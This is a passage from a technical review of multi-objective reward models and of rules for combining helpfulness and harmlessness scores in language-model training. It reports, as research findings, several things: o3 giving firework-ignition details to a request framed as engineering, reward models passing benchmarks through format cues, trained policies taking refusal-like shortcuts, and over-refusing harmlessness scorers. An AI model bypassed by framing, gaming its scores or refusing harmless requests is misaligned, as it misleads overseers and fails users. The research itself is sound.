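| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
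| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

The overall figures include some older test sets at half weight. Without them, ArmoRM averages 90.8 and the HelpSteer2 model 92.0.

This comparison doesn't show how much the 19 criteria contributed, because the gating network also learned from ten collections of pairs, and Wang and colleagues report no version that used those pairs without the separate criteria. The extra data may explain part of the improvement. It included 80,000 mathematics pairs from the same research project that supplied some of RewardBench's reasoning questions, and ArmoRM gained 10.9 points on reasoning, close to its largest gain of 11.7 on Chat Hard.

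### After ArmoRM

Preference pairs are plentiful and careful ratings are scarce, so models that learn only from ratings often rank responses less accurately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, address this by training on both at once. Their model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and several for individual criteria, and it minimises the two losses together:

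loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) + Σ_k (predicted_k − rating_k)²

Here s is the overall score. The first term averages over preference pairs and the second averages over rated responses, which can come from a different dataset. Unlike ArmoRM's regression stage, this training changes the shared network as well as the heads.

Joint training on 40,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the criterion heads' RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The overall head also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings, but only by 89.0 to 88.8. More impressively, their 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM with about 20,000 rated examples instead of 585,000.

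They also checked whether the scores stay reliable when a system optimises against them. For each prompt, they generated up to 405 responses, picked the one with the highest score, and had a separate reward model judge the pick. When they trained a pairwise model and a criterion model separately and averaged the scores, the picks were worse than with the pairwise model alone. With joint training, the picks kept improving as the number of responses grew. The judge was another learned reward model, not a person, so it could make the same mistakes as the model it was used to test.

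Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the overall head does well by itself. Under certain assumptions, there are constants c and ε such that

average criterion score ≥ c × overall score − ε

The main assumption is that the average of the ratings tends to rise with overall preference, which is reasonable for correctness and coherence. But the theorem limits only the average, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee a high score on any particular criterion. Answer A, for example, averages 0.60 despite a harmlessness score of 0.30. The experiments also don't test criteria that conflict, since neither of the rating datasets that Zhang and colleagues used has a harmlessness criterion.

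NVIDIA has moved toward collecting a single judgement for each pair of responses. Its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset contains about 40,000 pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages. Instead of rating five criteria, annotators place each pair on one scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and give a short reason. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these pairs scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, about ten points above the previous best. The data and the starting model both differ from earlier work, so the result doesn't establish whether one score works better than several, but it does show that a reward model can rank responses very well without separate criteria.

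A different line of research keeps several heads but drops the human labels for them. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained five heads, which they call experts, on ordinary preference pairs from online forums. A router, which works like ArmoRM's gating network, sets the weights by prompt. With k running over the experts, the basic loss is

loss = −log Σ_k π_k(prompt) × σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected))

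where π_k is the weight on expert k and r_k is that expert's score. Trained this way, the router gave every expert nearly the same weight and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues then added three penalties. One pushes the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, another makes it use all of them across many prompts, and the last discourages experts from agreeing with one another.

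The prompts fell into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. For each expert, Wang and colleagues checked the 50 prompts on which it had the most weight. With the penalties, 85 per cent of those prompts belonged to the expert's main category, up from 61 per cent. For example, the cooking expert got 88 per cent of the weight on a question about when to crack garlic. The penalties lowered overall accuracy from 72.9 to 70.2 per cent, but the model adapted better to an individual's preferences, gaining 26 points from 50 examples compared with 10 points without the penalties.

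However, these experts specialise by subject, and a developer can't tell from a cooking score whether an answer is helpful or safe. The experts make a reward model easier to inspect and personalise, but they don't provide the score vector needed to trade off one criterion against another.

### Do the scores measure what their labels say?

A developer who raises the weight on honesty needs the honesty score to measure honesty. ArmoRM's benchmark results don't show whether it does, because Wang and colleagues tested only the combined score. Swapping the names of the honesty and code-style heads would leave every result the same, because the gating network uses only the heads' numerical scores.

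A high correlation between two heads doesn't prove that either has the wrong label, because the human ratings are also highly correlated. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness, which means that one rating accounts for about 89 per cent of the variation in the other. Two heads that predicted these ratings perfectly would be almost interchangeable. In the first HelpSteer dataset, which ArmoRM was trained on, the correlation was 0.853.

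Ratings of correctness and usefulness may be correlated because a wrong answer is rarely useful, or because annotators form one general impression and apply it to both questions. Either way, the data has few examples from which a model could learn to distinguish the two. A model with nineteen heads can therefore provide far fewer than nineteen independent pieces of information.

A better test uses pairs of responses whose human ratings differ clearly on one criterion and hardly at all on the rest. The head for that criterion should pick the higher-rated response, and do so more reliably than the other heads. HelpSteer2 has the ratings needed to build such pairs, but there will be few of them for helpfulness and correctness.

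A score's name can be misleading. The score from Tanwar and Atanasova's specialist harmlessness models would be more accurately called "refusal". The models were right 99 per cent of the time on dangerous requests from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, but 6 per cent of the time on harmless requests that merely contained alarming words, because they still preferred the refusal.

The helpfulness label has a similar problem. On hard items from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following, the helpfulness models chose the better answer 96 per cent of the time and the harmlessness models 16 per cent. On one set of LLMBar items, where the worse answer is deliberately tempting, the helpfulness models scored 23 per cent and the harmlessness models 74 per cent. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading answers. A simpler explanation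 is that the helpfulness models favour answers that look eager and polished while the harmlessness models mark them down, which would produce the same pattern even if neither understood the instruction.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. For each specialist, they found the 10 per cent of neurons (the individual units in the network's layers) that were most active on its own kind of data, set those neurons to zero, and tested the model again.

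| Neurons set to zero | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models | −12 points | Slight gain |
| Helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models | +5 points | −7 points |

They read this as evidence that the neurons support one criterion and suppress the other, but the detailed results could also mean that removing the neurons damaged the models more generally. After the harmlessness models lost these neurons, their accuracy fell from 99 to 71 per cent on the dangerous XSTest requests and rose from 6 to 33 per cent on the harmless ones. Both figures, like most of the others, moved toward the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Damaging any important part of a model would have this effect, including raising accuracy that started as low as 6 per cent.

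The evidence about the mixed models, which learned from both kinds of pair, is stronger. Their helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Setting the shared neurons to zero lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to neurons that served only one criterion lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

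Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons do the same job for both criteria by copying the neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They recorded +1 if the two specialists' values changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. The two kinds of training therefore seem to compete for the same neurons, but only the harmlessness tasks provide clear evidence of this.

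The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, and each returned a single score. The heads of a multi-head model also share a network, so the same competition could occur there. Joint training helped in SMORM, perhaps because its criteria mostly agree with overall preference, but helpfulness and harmlessness often don't.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

RewardBench has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher. In RewardBench 2, a newer version, the model has to pick the best of several responses. Every item has a correct answer, so neither test has a choice like the one between painkiller answers A and C. A model gets no credit for identifying two responses as incomparable.

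A benchmark's categories also don't correspond to the criteria a model scores. None of the five heads in the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model rates safety, but the model scored 92.8 per cent on RewardBench's safety category, higher than ArmoRM. Wang and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that helpful responses also tend to be safe. A developer who wanted to make the model more cautious would have no safety score to adjust.

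The way developers combine the heads can also inflate the result. To train language models, Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench's own prompts, so a RewardBench score computed with those weights would partly measure how well the weights had been fitted to the test.

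A reward model can pass RewardBench's mathematics questions by recognising the format, because the better response puts its answer in a box and the worse one puts it after a heading. GPT-4 also decided which response was correct for some of the Chat Hard items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. The best models now score above 95 per cent on the benchmark. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues no longer consider RewardBench relevant for comparing the strongest reward models.

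The same heads can score much lower on newer, harder benchmarks. The criterion heads of the 2-billion-parameter SMORM scored 65.4 on RewardBench but only 54.1 on RM-Bench. Both benchmarks test the combined score. To check a single head, a developer has to compare its predictions with human ratings on that criterion for responses the model has not seen. How well a head can do on this test depends on how much the raters agree, and for coherence in HelpSteer2 their agreement was only 0.43 even after filtering.

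## How can several scores be combined into one number?

Accurate scores on each criterion don't determine which response is best overall. A training algorithm needs one number for each response, and so does a system that sends whichever candidate scores highest. A scalarisation is any rule that turns a score vector into a single number. Every scalarisation determines how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another, whether or not the developer thought about it.

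### The rules and what they assume

In these formulas, h is each painkiller answer's helpfulness score and s is its harmlessness score. Answer D never wins, because A and B both dominate it.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5h + 0.5s | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.575 | A |
| Weighted sum, 60% on harmlessness | 0.4h + 0.6s | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 | C |
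| Product | h × s | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 | B |
| Minimum | min(h, s) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| Threshold of 0.5 on harmlessness | h if s ≥ 0.5, otherwise s − 1 | −0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| Harmlessness first | s, with h breaking ties | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | C |

A weighted sum trades one score against another at a fixed rate. If harmlessness has 60 per cent of the weight and helpfulness has 40 per cent, a loss of 0.02 in harmlessness lowers the total as much as a loss of 0.03 in helpfulness, even if the answer is already close to dangerous.

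The product responds to proportional changes in each score, so doubling one score makes up for halving the other. Taking 0.1 off a harmlessness score of 0.9 lowers the product by a ninth, but taking 0.1 off a score of 0.2 halves it. A zero on either criterion makes the product zero. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists a version with exponents, h^a × s^b, in which a larger exponent gives a criterion more weight.

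With the minimum, a high score can't compensate for a low one, so A's helpfulness of 0.90 doesn't raise its total. Improving any score except the lowest also doesn't change the total. Raising A's helpfulness to 1.00 would leave its total at 0.30, although the new version dominates the old one.

A threshold makes harmlessness a requirement, and extra safety beyond it does not raise the score. The s − 1 in the formula puts every answer that fails below every answer that passes. The winner depends on the threshold. A wins if the threshold is at most 0.30, B if it is above 0.30 and at most 0.60, and C if it is above 0.60 and at most 0.95.

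Under strict priority (lexicographic order), no gain in helpfulness can make up for even the smallest loss of harmlessness. This rule is drastic when scores are noisy, because a meaningless difference of 0.01 in harmlessness overrides everything else.

If harmlessness (s) and helpfulness (h) are scored from 0 to 1 in hundredths, the weighted sum 101s + h gives harmlessness strict priority, because an extra 0.01 of harmlessness adds 1.01 and helpfulness can add at most 1. If the scores can be any real numbers in that range, no formula can do this. Each harmlessness score would need a separate interval of the number line to hold its combined scores with every level of helpfulness. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and there are more possible harmlessness scores than fractions, so there can't be enough separate intervals. A ranking can therefore order every pair of responses even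 when no single score can represent it.

### Why no weighted sum chooses B

The product, the minimum and the threshold all choose B, but a weighted sum never does, whatever the weights. Let w be the weight on harmlessness, between 0 and 1:

total(A) = 0.90(1 − w) + 0.30w

total(B) = 0.55(1 − w) + 0.60w

total(C) = 0.20(1 − w) + 0.95w

The average of the totals for A and C is

0.55(1 − w) + 0.625w = total(B) + 0.025w

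The higher of two numbers is never below their average, so A or C beats B if w is above zero. If w is zero, only helpfulness counts and A wins with 0.90.

On a graph with helpfulness along the bottom and harmlessness up the side, the straight line from A to C passes through (0.55, 0.625), just above B at (0.55, 0.60). Choosing the answer with the highest weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right until it touches an answer. The weights set the ruler's tilt, but at any tilt it reaches A or C before B. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) state more generally in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours an option in a concave region of the Pareto front, a dent like the one at B.

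B comes closest to winning when w is about 0.52, where A and C tie at 0.589 and B scores 0.576. If a developer slowly raised the weight on harmlessness, the winner would switch from the response with full dosing details to the one with no figures, and the compromise would never win.

A developer who cares only about average scores has no reason to want B. A policy that sends A to half its users and C to the other half averages 0.55 for helpfulness, the same as B, and 0.625 for harmlessness, which is higher than B's score. But half the users would be told the amounts at which the drug becomes dangerous, and the other half would learn almost nothing. A developer who wants each user to get a reasonably safe and useful answer needs a different rule.

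### Weights need a common scale

B lies below the line from A to C partly because of the scale used for the scores. If we replace each score with its logarithm, B lies above the line and an equally weighted sum chooses it. This is because adding logarithms ranks the answers in the same order as multiplying the scores, and B has the highest product.

Changing the units of a score can change which response wins. If harmlessness is scored from 0 to 10 while helpfulness is still scored from 0 to 1, equal weights choose C instead of A, because they have the same effect as a 91 per cent weight on harmlessness had when both scores ran from 0 to 1. The developer therefore has to decide how much one point on each scale should count before "equal weights" has a clear meaning.

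The rules differ in how sensitive they are to such changes:

| Rule | Multiply all harmlessness scores by 10 | Add 2 to all helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Winner can change | No effect |
| Product | No effect | Winner can change |
| Minimum | Winner can change | Winner can change |
| Threshold, adjusted to match | No effect | No effect |
| Strict priority | No effect | No effect |

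You can multiply scores that have different units, but each score needs a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to the helpfulness scores, for example, changes the products to 0.87 for A, 1.53 for B and 2.09 for C, so C wins instead of B.

For reward models trained on preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores on each prompt. Until that constant is fixed, taking the product or minimum of several scores, or comparing a score with a fixed threshold, has no clear meaning.

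Choosing a weight can be simple when the scales are known. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) scores search agents on their final answer and on finding useful documents along the way. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers gave the document score a weight of 0.25. This bonus can separate attempts with similar answers, but a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. To help choose the weight, they tried several values on 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts with different answer scores. This check takes little work, and any developer with saved responses could make it before training.

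### A sum that behaves like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule from the aim that a response should be good on every criterion. They count a response as good on a criterion if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of this directly:

p_k = σ(r_k(response) − r_k(reference))

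Here r_k is the reward model's score on criterion k. Subtracting the reference's score cancels any arbitrary constant, so zero now means "as good as the reference". The derivation takes four steps:

1. Suppose we sampled responses from the starting policy and kept only the good ones. A response y would then appear in proportion to π₀(y) × p(y), where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting policy and p(y) is the probability that it is good. This is the distribution we want.
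2. Training that maximises a reward u with a KL penalty of weight β leads, in the ideal case, to a policy in which y appears in proportion to π₀(y) × exp(u(y) / β).
3. If β is 1, the two distributions match when u(y) = log p(y). Other values of β make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.
4. If the judgements on different criteria are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is p₁ × p₂ × … The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

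The reward is therefore

u = Σ_k log σ(r_k(response) − r_k(reference))

Each term is negative, approaching zero as the response becomes clearly better than the reference and falling without limit as it becomes worse. A response that already does well on one criterion has little left to gain there, so further improvement can't offset a failure on another. The rule acts as a soft "and" because it uses the probability that a response is good on every criterion instead of a strict pass or fail.

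Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The balanced one beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each criterion, and the other does so with probability 0.45 on one criterion and 0.99 on the other. The raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to 4.39 for each response, so a plain sum can't separate them. The balanced response has a 0.81 probability of being good on both criteria, compared with 0.45 for the other. With β at 1, the new reward favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

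To apply this to the painkiller answers, we can read each score in the table as the probability of beating the reference.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores, measured from the reference | 1.35 | 0.61 | 1.56 | C |
| Sum of log-sigmoid scores | −1.31 | −1.11 | −1.66 | B |

The log-sigmoid sum gives the same ranking as the product, since it is the product's logarithm.

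The independence assumption in step 4 is the weak point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can't determine how often a response is good on both criteria. If the judges who find an answer helpful and those who find it harmless overlap as much as possible, the probability of both is min(h, s), and B wins. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, the probability is h + s − 1. That gives 0.20 for A and 0.15 for B and C, so A wins, as it does with equal weights. The product corresponds to an overlap between these extremes. For answer A, the two judgements are probably correlated, because a judge who pictures a careful parent will find it both helpful and harmless, and a judge who pictures someone planning an overdose may find it neither.

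The rule has no weights, but the choice of references has a similar effect. A lower reference is easier to beat, so the reward on that criterion levels off sooner and training concentrates on the others. When Wang and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone, they used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores. They chose lower references when they combined the two criteria, because a policy that has to satisfy both is less likely to level off too early. A developer still has to decide what counts as good enough, but a sample response is easier to debate than a numerical weight.

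Wang and colleagues tested the rule with two small reward models trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums. A response succeeded if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both criteria. The log-sigmoid sum did better both in reinforcement learning and when the system only picked the best of up to 191 samples. Policies trained on raw harmlessness scores often took the shortcut of telling users to see a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer, much as answer C does, and the log-sigmoid sum made this less common.

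The comparison with weighted sums was fair, although it counted a response as successful only if it met every criterion, which is also what the rule rewards. The experiment shows that the rule produces balanced responses, but it can't show that a developer should want balance.

### The rules in practice

Meta's Llama 2 chat models switched between two scores instead of adding them. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and mixed some of the other criterion's data into each. For the safety model, the mix was 90 per cent safety data and 10 per cent helpfulness data. In policy training, the reward was

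s, if the prompt belongs to a set of safety prompts or s is below a threshold t

h, otherwise

Suppose the painkiller question is not in the safety set and t is 0.5. A fails the threshold and gets its safety score of 0.30, while B and C pass and get their helpfulness scores of 0.55 and 0.20. B wins, but A outranks C because the rule compares A's safety with C's helpfulness. A low threshold limits this problem, since an answer that fails can never score more than t. If the question is in the safety set, only safety counts and C wins, so labelling the prompts matters as much as setting the threshold.

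*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a method that sets a limit on harm and lets training find the weight. Alongside the helpfulness reward r, its cost model gives each response a score c that rises with harmfulness. Besides comparing responses for harm, annotators mark each one as safe or unsafe. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, the cost model's loss has the usual Bradley-Terry term plus a term for each response:

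−log σ(c) if the response is unsafe, −log σ(−c) if it is safe

These terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the cost score the meaningful zero that a Bradley-Terry score lacks. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward r among those whose average cost is at most d. To enforce the limit, it maximises the average of

r − λ(c − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training (*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the objective in this form). The algorithm updates the policy and λ in turn. If the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, and otherwise it falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which adapts the method to models that also take images, uses this update:

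ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J

Here J is the average cost measured from the limit, and α sets the size of the step. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive. Both methods also divide by 1 + λ, so the weight on harm is effectively λ / (1 + λ). Safe RLHF therefore trains on a weighted sum at any moment. The developer chooses a limit instead of a weight, and λ adjusts automatically if the two models' scores have different units.

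The limit applies to the average, so safer answers can offset less safe ones. Suppose we require an average harmlessness of at least 0.60 for the painkiller answers. Always sending B meets this exactly, with a helpfulness of 0.55. Sending A 54 per cent of the time and C 46 per cent of the time also meets it, with an average helpfulness of 0.58. Maximising helpfulness under this limit therefore favours the mixture, even though more than half the users would get A, the least safe of the three answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes this kind of limit from the safety of a single response, which requires that response's own cost to be zero or less.

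*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method also does not guarantee that the finished policy stays within its limit. It replaces the limit on average cost with one that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later variants, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs and another that applies the trade-off during text generation, without changing the language model's parameters.

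OpenAI chose a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward that OpenAI used in safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to comply or refuse according to the intent that a prompt suggested. One of them, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a firework composition from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise. It refused when a blunter request asked for the same information. The newer reward grades the response instead:

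r = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h can be high either because the response does what the user asked or because it helps indirectly, for instance with a safer alternative or a well-explained refusal.

This broad definition of helpfulness can matter as much as the formula. B has the highest product, 0.33, while C's is 0.19. But if a grader raised C's helpfulness from 0.20 to 0.35 for sending the user to a pharmacist, C's product would be 0.3325, slightly higher than B's.

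Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety constraints, but the product of the two scores enforces safety less strictly than that. It rules a response out completely only when the safety score is zero. A response with h = 1 and s = 0.6 scores 0.6, which is higher than a fully compliant response with h = 0.5.

To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with refusals, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. An automated grader rated the safe-completion model safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than a point higher than the refusal model's on a four-point helpfulness scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and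 colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts, and their ratings broadly matched these results. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent for the other model. They found its response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins in the human comparison, but those two models differ in many other ways.

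These results are good for safe completions as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying h and s. The two models also learned from different example responses before reinforcement learning began, and Yuan and colleagues report no version that added the two scores instead. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that takes the same general approach, training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

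### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise a scalar reward, which is a single number. It argues that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also solve special cases such as learning with several objectives.

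Vamplew and colleagues replied that the general case is a list of rewards, not a single reward as Silver and his co-authors had claimed. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that can handle lists can also handle single rewards, but not the reverse. They also pointed out that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs and that no single number can represent strict priority.

The point about missed trade-offs is correct, but it applies to weighted sums, not to single numbers in general. The product h × s is also a single number, and it chooses B. An agent with several rewards must eventually choose an action too, and Vamplew and colleagues expect it to do so using something like a utility function. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to combine the scores.

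Developers have good reasons to combine the scores late. If they keep the separate scores, they can still change the balance between criteria and find out which trade-off caused a bad decision.

Vamplew and colleagues' biological argument is less convincing. They note that animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and that even if the brain combines these into a single value, the weight of each changes with circumstances. Food, for example, matters more to a hungry animal. But a single score can take hunger into account too, much as ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt.

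Vamplew and colleagues also raise a safety concern about an agent imagined by Silver and his co-authors, which is rewarded for every round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people and even build a company to get more. They find this uncomfortably close to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. The danger is real, but it comes from leaving out things that matter, so extra criteria help only if they include what was missing.

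### What a scalar reward can't express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a theorem about part of this dispute in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider an agent that acts over many steps and receives several rewards at each step. Each policy has an expected total for each reward, with later rewards counting for less. They define a task as a ranking of all possible policies based on those totals. They prove that if a single reward function can produce the same ranking, so can a weighted sum of the original rewards.

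A single reward therefore can't express a task that ranks policies by their lowest total, by a threshold or by strict priority, except in trivial cases, such as when the same criterion always has the lowest total.

The painkiller answers show why. Suppose the task is to rank policies by the lower of their two average scores.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Lower of the two |
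|---|---|---|---|
| Always send A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always send C | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.55 |

With a single reward for each answer, the coin-toss policy earns the average of the rewards for A and C. That average can't be higher than both rewards. But in this task the coin toss ranks above both of the other policies, so no single reward can reproduce the ranking.

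The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The ranking uses only expected totals. How the scores fall on individual occasions makes no difference.
- The reward has to rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best one. If only the best policy mattered, some reward would always work, as long as that policy makes no random choices and depends only on the current situation. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect ones correctly as well.
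- The reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action, and not on what happened earlier. This is what "Markovian" means.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi assumed that if two lotteries give every member of the group the same expected utility, the group values them equally. From this he derived that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

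Harsanyi's assumption is easy to question when it is applied to criteria instead of people. If an answer E scores 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.625 for harmlessness, sending E to everyone gives the same averages as the coin toss between A and C. The assumption then implies that the two policies are equally good, but a developer who wants every user to get a balanced answer would prefer to send E.

The theorem allows a reward model to score each response individually by min(h, s). Always sending B then scores 0.55, while tossing a coin between A and C scores only 0.25 on average. This task differs from the one in the table because it rewards balance within each response rather than in the averages.

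The Markovian assumption hardly matters here either, because the reward model takes the complete response as input. Skalse and Abate mention a similar exception to a related theorem for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each situation. They set it aside because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. But text generation has this shape, since each partial response can be built in only one way, word by word.

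The theorem does apply to Safe RLHF, because Safe RLHF's limit is on an average. In the earlier example, the best policy sent A 54 per cent of the time. When λ is about 1.08, sending A, sending C and every mixture of the two earn the same reward, so training needs the limit as well as the reward to find the right proportion.

One number can therefore be enough to score single responses if the developer can rank every pair of score vectors and the ranking has no sudden jumps like those of strict priority. But if A and C are incomparable, the developer has no such ranking, and any order between them comes from the formula rather than anyone's judgement of the two answers.

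## How is a language model trained when its scores conflict?

Training may not follow the weights a developer chooses. Suppose a developer weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally and trains a policy on the sum. One score may vary so much more than the other that it determines almost every update. An update that raises the total may also lower one of the two scores. Some researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, while others avoid fixing the weights in advance and train policies that a user can adjust later.

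### One criterion drowns out the other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the policy write several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (total score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the group consists of three answers about painkillers, A, B and C, and the reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1 but harmlessness from 0 to 10.

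| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from harmlessness alone | Each criterion normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 3.0 | −0.97 | −0.97 | +0.03 |
| B | 0.55 | 6.0 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 9.5 | +1.03 | +1.02 | +0.02 |

Helpfulness has half the weight but almost no influence on training, because a criterion's influence also depends on how far its scores spread within a group. The developer could lower the weight on harmlessness to compensate, but the spread differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the policy learns.

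Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each criterion separately. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, has three steps:

1. For each criterion, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the criterion's weight and add them up.
3. Rescale the sums across all prompts in the batch, so that adding more criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

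The last column of the table shows the result of the first two steps with equal weights. Helpfulness now favors A about as strongly as harmlessness favors C, so the advantages are close to zero.

Liu and colleagues had a different reason for the change: GRPO discards information. Suppose the policy writes two responses, each graded pass or fail on two criteria. If the first response fails both and the second passes one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second passes both, the advantages are the same, even though its lead is larger. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 in that case.

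Normalising each criterion separately doesn't resolve a direct conflict, though. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two of three responses pass only the first criterion and the third passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GDPO gives non-zero advantages for each criterion, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, which is true of each criterion alone but not of the equally weighted sum.

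The reported gains come from criteria that a program can check. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had to call software tools in a set format scored higher on both correctness and format with GDPO than with GRPO, over five runs. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy with GDPO was up to 6.3 per cent higher for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 2.3 per cent higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and more answers stayed short.

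Two later comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness found little or no benefit from using GDPO instead of GRPO. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Average helpfulness was 5.17 with GDPO and 5.11 with GRPO, and harmlessness was 6.44 with GDPO and 6.41 with GRPO. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement on either criterion with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

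Criteria whose scores have equal spread can still differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that when one criterion is much easier than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. Increasing the weight on the harder criterion sometimes failed to correct this. It was more effective to count the easy score only when the hard one reached a threshold, for example by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. Changing the weights then had more of the intended effect.

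### An update that harms one criterion

Each criterion has a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the average score on that criterion fastest. Real policies have billions of parameters, but two are enough to show a conflict. Let the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness be

g_h = (4, 1) and g_s = (−1, 1)

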